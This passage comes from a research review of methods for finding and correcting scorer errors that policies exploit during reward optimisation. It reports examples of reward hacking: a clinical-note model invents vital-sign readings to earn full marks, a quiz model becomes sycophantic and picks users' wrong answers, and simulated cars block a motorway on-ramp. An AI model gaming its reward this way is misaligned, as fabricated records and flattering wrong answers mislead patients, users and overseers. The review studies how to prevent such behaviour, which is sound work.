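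Each draw from the reference policy has probability ε/K of being a particular bad output. Finding all K takes on the order of (K/ε) · log K labels, most of them spent on the last few outputs. Under strong enough pressure, the envelope gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)), so 2(K + 1) · ln(K/δ) labels are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ. This is of order K · log K, which no other distribution can improve on.

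With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, about 1,500 envelope labels are enough with 95% probability. With the same probability, even 71,000 reference labels would leave at least 12 bad outputs uncorrected. If the scorer rates bad outputs one point above the good one, those 12 would make up at least 11% of the policy's outputs at λ = 6.9 and about 99% at λ = 13.8.

The model includes only one good output, which favours the envelope. With more good outputs, the envelope would also raise the probability of rare, harmless ones, and people would have to label those too. In simulations with four bad outputs that the scorer overrated by different amounts, removing more than 90% of the regret took 16 labels with five outputs in total, 32 with nine and 64 with 17. A language model has far more rare outputs than people could label, so in practice a correction has to generalise from the labelled outputs to similar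 ones.

### Clinical notes and sycophantic answers

In the paper's main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The scorer, an 8-billion-parameter model, used a *rubric* (a written list of criteria) that rewarded complete documentation. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and supplied the true reward. GPT-5.6 Sol read eight labelled notes and rewrote the rubric to correct the scorer's mistakes.

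The original rubric gave credit for recording vital signs, so the scorer overrated notes with made-up readings. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings. The scorer gave it full marks.

The table shows the results after training against each corrected rubric, averaged over three runs. "Fabrication" is the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs. Before training, quality was 0.651 and fabrication was 1.6%.

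| Source of labelled notes | Quality, 64 updates | Fabrication, 64 updates | Quality, 128 updates | Fabrication, 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Optimised policy | 0.680 | 0.5% | – | – |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 0.658 | 1.0% |

After 128 updates, quality was 0.095 higher with envelope labels than with reference labels (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). It was only 0.007 higher than the untrained model's, well within the uncertainty, so the correction prevented harm but did not clearly improve the notes. An earlier version with different models gave a similar result in a single run. Fabrication was 17.4% with reference labels and 0.2% with envelope labels.

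Labelling the optimised policy's own notes worked at least as well as the envelope, and the two methods chose 17 of the same 24 notes. The envelope formula explains why. The true reward and the scores all lie between 0 and 1, so S = 2 covers any possible disagreement between them. The experiment used λ = 10, and a note hundreds of tokens long usually has a probability far below exp(−20). With S = 2, the sampler would therefore accept nearly every draw, making the envelope almost identical to the optimised policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead set S for each transcript, up to a limit of 256, so that the sampler would accept about 80% of draws. At that acceptance rate, the coverage term is at least 390 million, so the regret bound guarantees nothing useful. The experiment is good evidence for labelling what the optimised policy writes, but not for the extra reweighting.

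The sycophancy experiment avoids most of these complications. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between the right answer to a quiz question and a wrong one that the user had suggested. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting the model at λ = 4 towards a scorer that rewarded agreeing with the user raised this to 37.7%. Labels then corrected the scores of individual answers to 58 questions.

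| Source of labelled answers | Error after 256 draws | Error after 58 different answers | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.5% | 36.9% | over 14,000 |
| Optimised policy | 4.8% | 21.6% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 19.4% | 450 |

The difference in draws overstates the saving in expert time, because an expert needs to label each distinct answer only once. There are two answers to each question, so a developer could also label all 116. When compared by the number of distinct answers labelled, the envelope and the optimised policy are close, and both do much better than the reference policy.

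The envelope does much better than the optimised policy as a source of outputs to label when a scorer overrates several outputs by different amounts. In the simulations with four such outputs, the optimised policy concentrated on the most overrated one, so labels from it corrected only that error, while labels from the envelope corrected all four. Iterated training should also reveal the errors, one or two per round, though the paper leaves this to future work. The envelope can also help when a scorer *underrates* good outputs, because optimisation drives the policy away from them and its samples then seldom reveal the mistake.

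### Rubrics for the highest scores

*Chasing the Tail*, by Junkai Zhang and colleagues, also looks for the damage among the highest-scoring outputs, which the reference policy rarely produces. As Dandapanthula and colleagues describe it, the method builds rubrics from strong examples taken from sources other than the policy being trained. The rubrics can then distinguish excellent answers from good ones before that policy has produced any excellent ones. But examples chosen for their quality may not include the exploits that a particular scorer will reward. In the clinical experiment, a collection of excellent notes might never have prompted a rule against invented vital signs, whereas a single labelled exploit made the need for one obvious. The expert effort goes into finding good examples and checking the rubrics, and it doesn't grow with the number of outputs later scored in training.

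### Repairing a hand-written reward

Some scorers are formulas that a person wrote. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the formula and learn a correction to add to it. They study control tasks instead of language models. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join.

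Each round trains a policy on the current reward and asks for preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The correction then has three aims:

- to make the repaired reward agree with the preferences;
- to stay close to zero on pairs that the original formula already ranked correctly;
- on pairs that it ranked wrongly, to lower the reward of the worse behaviour instead of raising that of the better one.

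Suppose the formula gives the blocked ramp 10 points and ordinary driving 6, but people prefer the ordinary driving. Adding 5 points to ordinary driving would fix the ranking, but it would also reward the reference policy's mediocre behaviour. Subtracting 5 from the blocked ramp removes the exploit without rewarding that behaviour. When the researchers dropped the last two aims, training became less stable and performance fell in all four tasks.

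They also prove that if the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the comparisons include the trained policy's behaviour. If the reference policy were better, the repaired reward would rank it higher, and training would have moved to a different policy. The proof assumes that preferences are error-free and cover every pair of possible runs, and that training always finds the best policy.

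In experiments with three random seeds, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end. One alternative also repaired the formula but queried the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most, and it did worse. Comparing the optimised policy with a different policy was therefore more informative than choosing pairs by the reward models' disagreement. In a task of giving insulin to a diabetic patient, however, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made performance worse again.

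### What the labels cost

The expert time these methods need has not been measured, because gold models, language models, simulators or known quiz answers supplied the labels. Four rounds of iterated training used about 4,000 comparisons. At the *AlpacaFarm* rate of about 30 cents per judgement, those would cost roughly $1,200, plus the cost of training a new scorer and policy in every round.

The clinical correction needed only eight labels, but each took much more work than a comparison. The reviewer read a transcript and a note, rated the note, counted its errors and explained them. Those explanations let the editing model turn a few examples into a general rule. The method also requires an extra training run to produce the optimised policy whose outputs people label.

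Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method needs substantially fewer preferences than methods that learn a reward from scratch. But each preference compares two complete runs, which last 5,760 steps each in the insulin task, and the researchers say collecting enough judgements from human experts would be prohibitively expensive.

Checking a correction can take more labels than making it. In the clinical experiment, the reviewer scored 64 notes from each trained model, eight times as many as the rubric editor had seen. A sample of that size would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected 15% of notes, but about half the time it would miss one that affected 1%.
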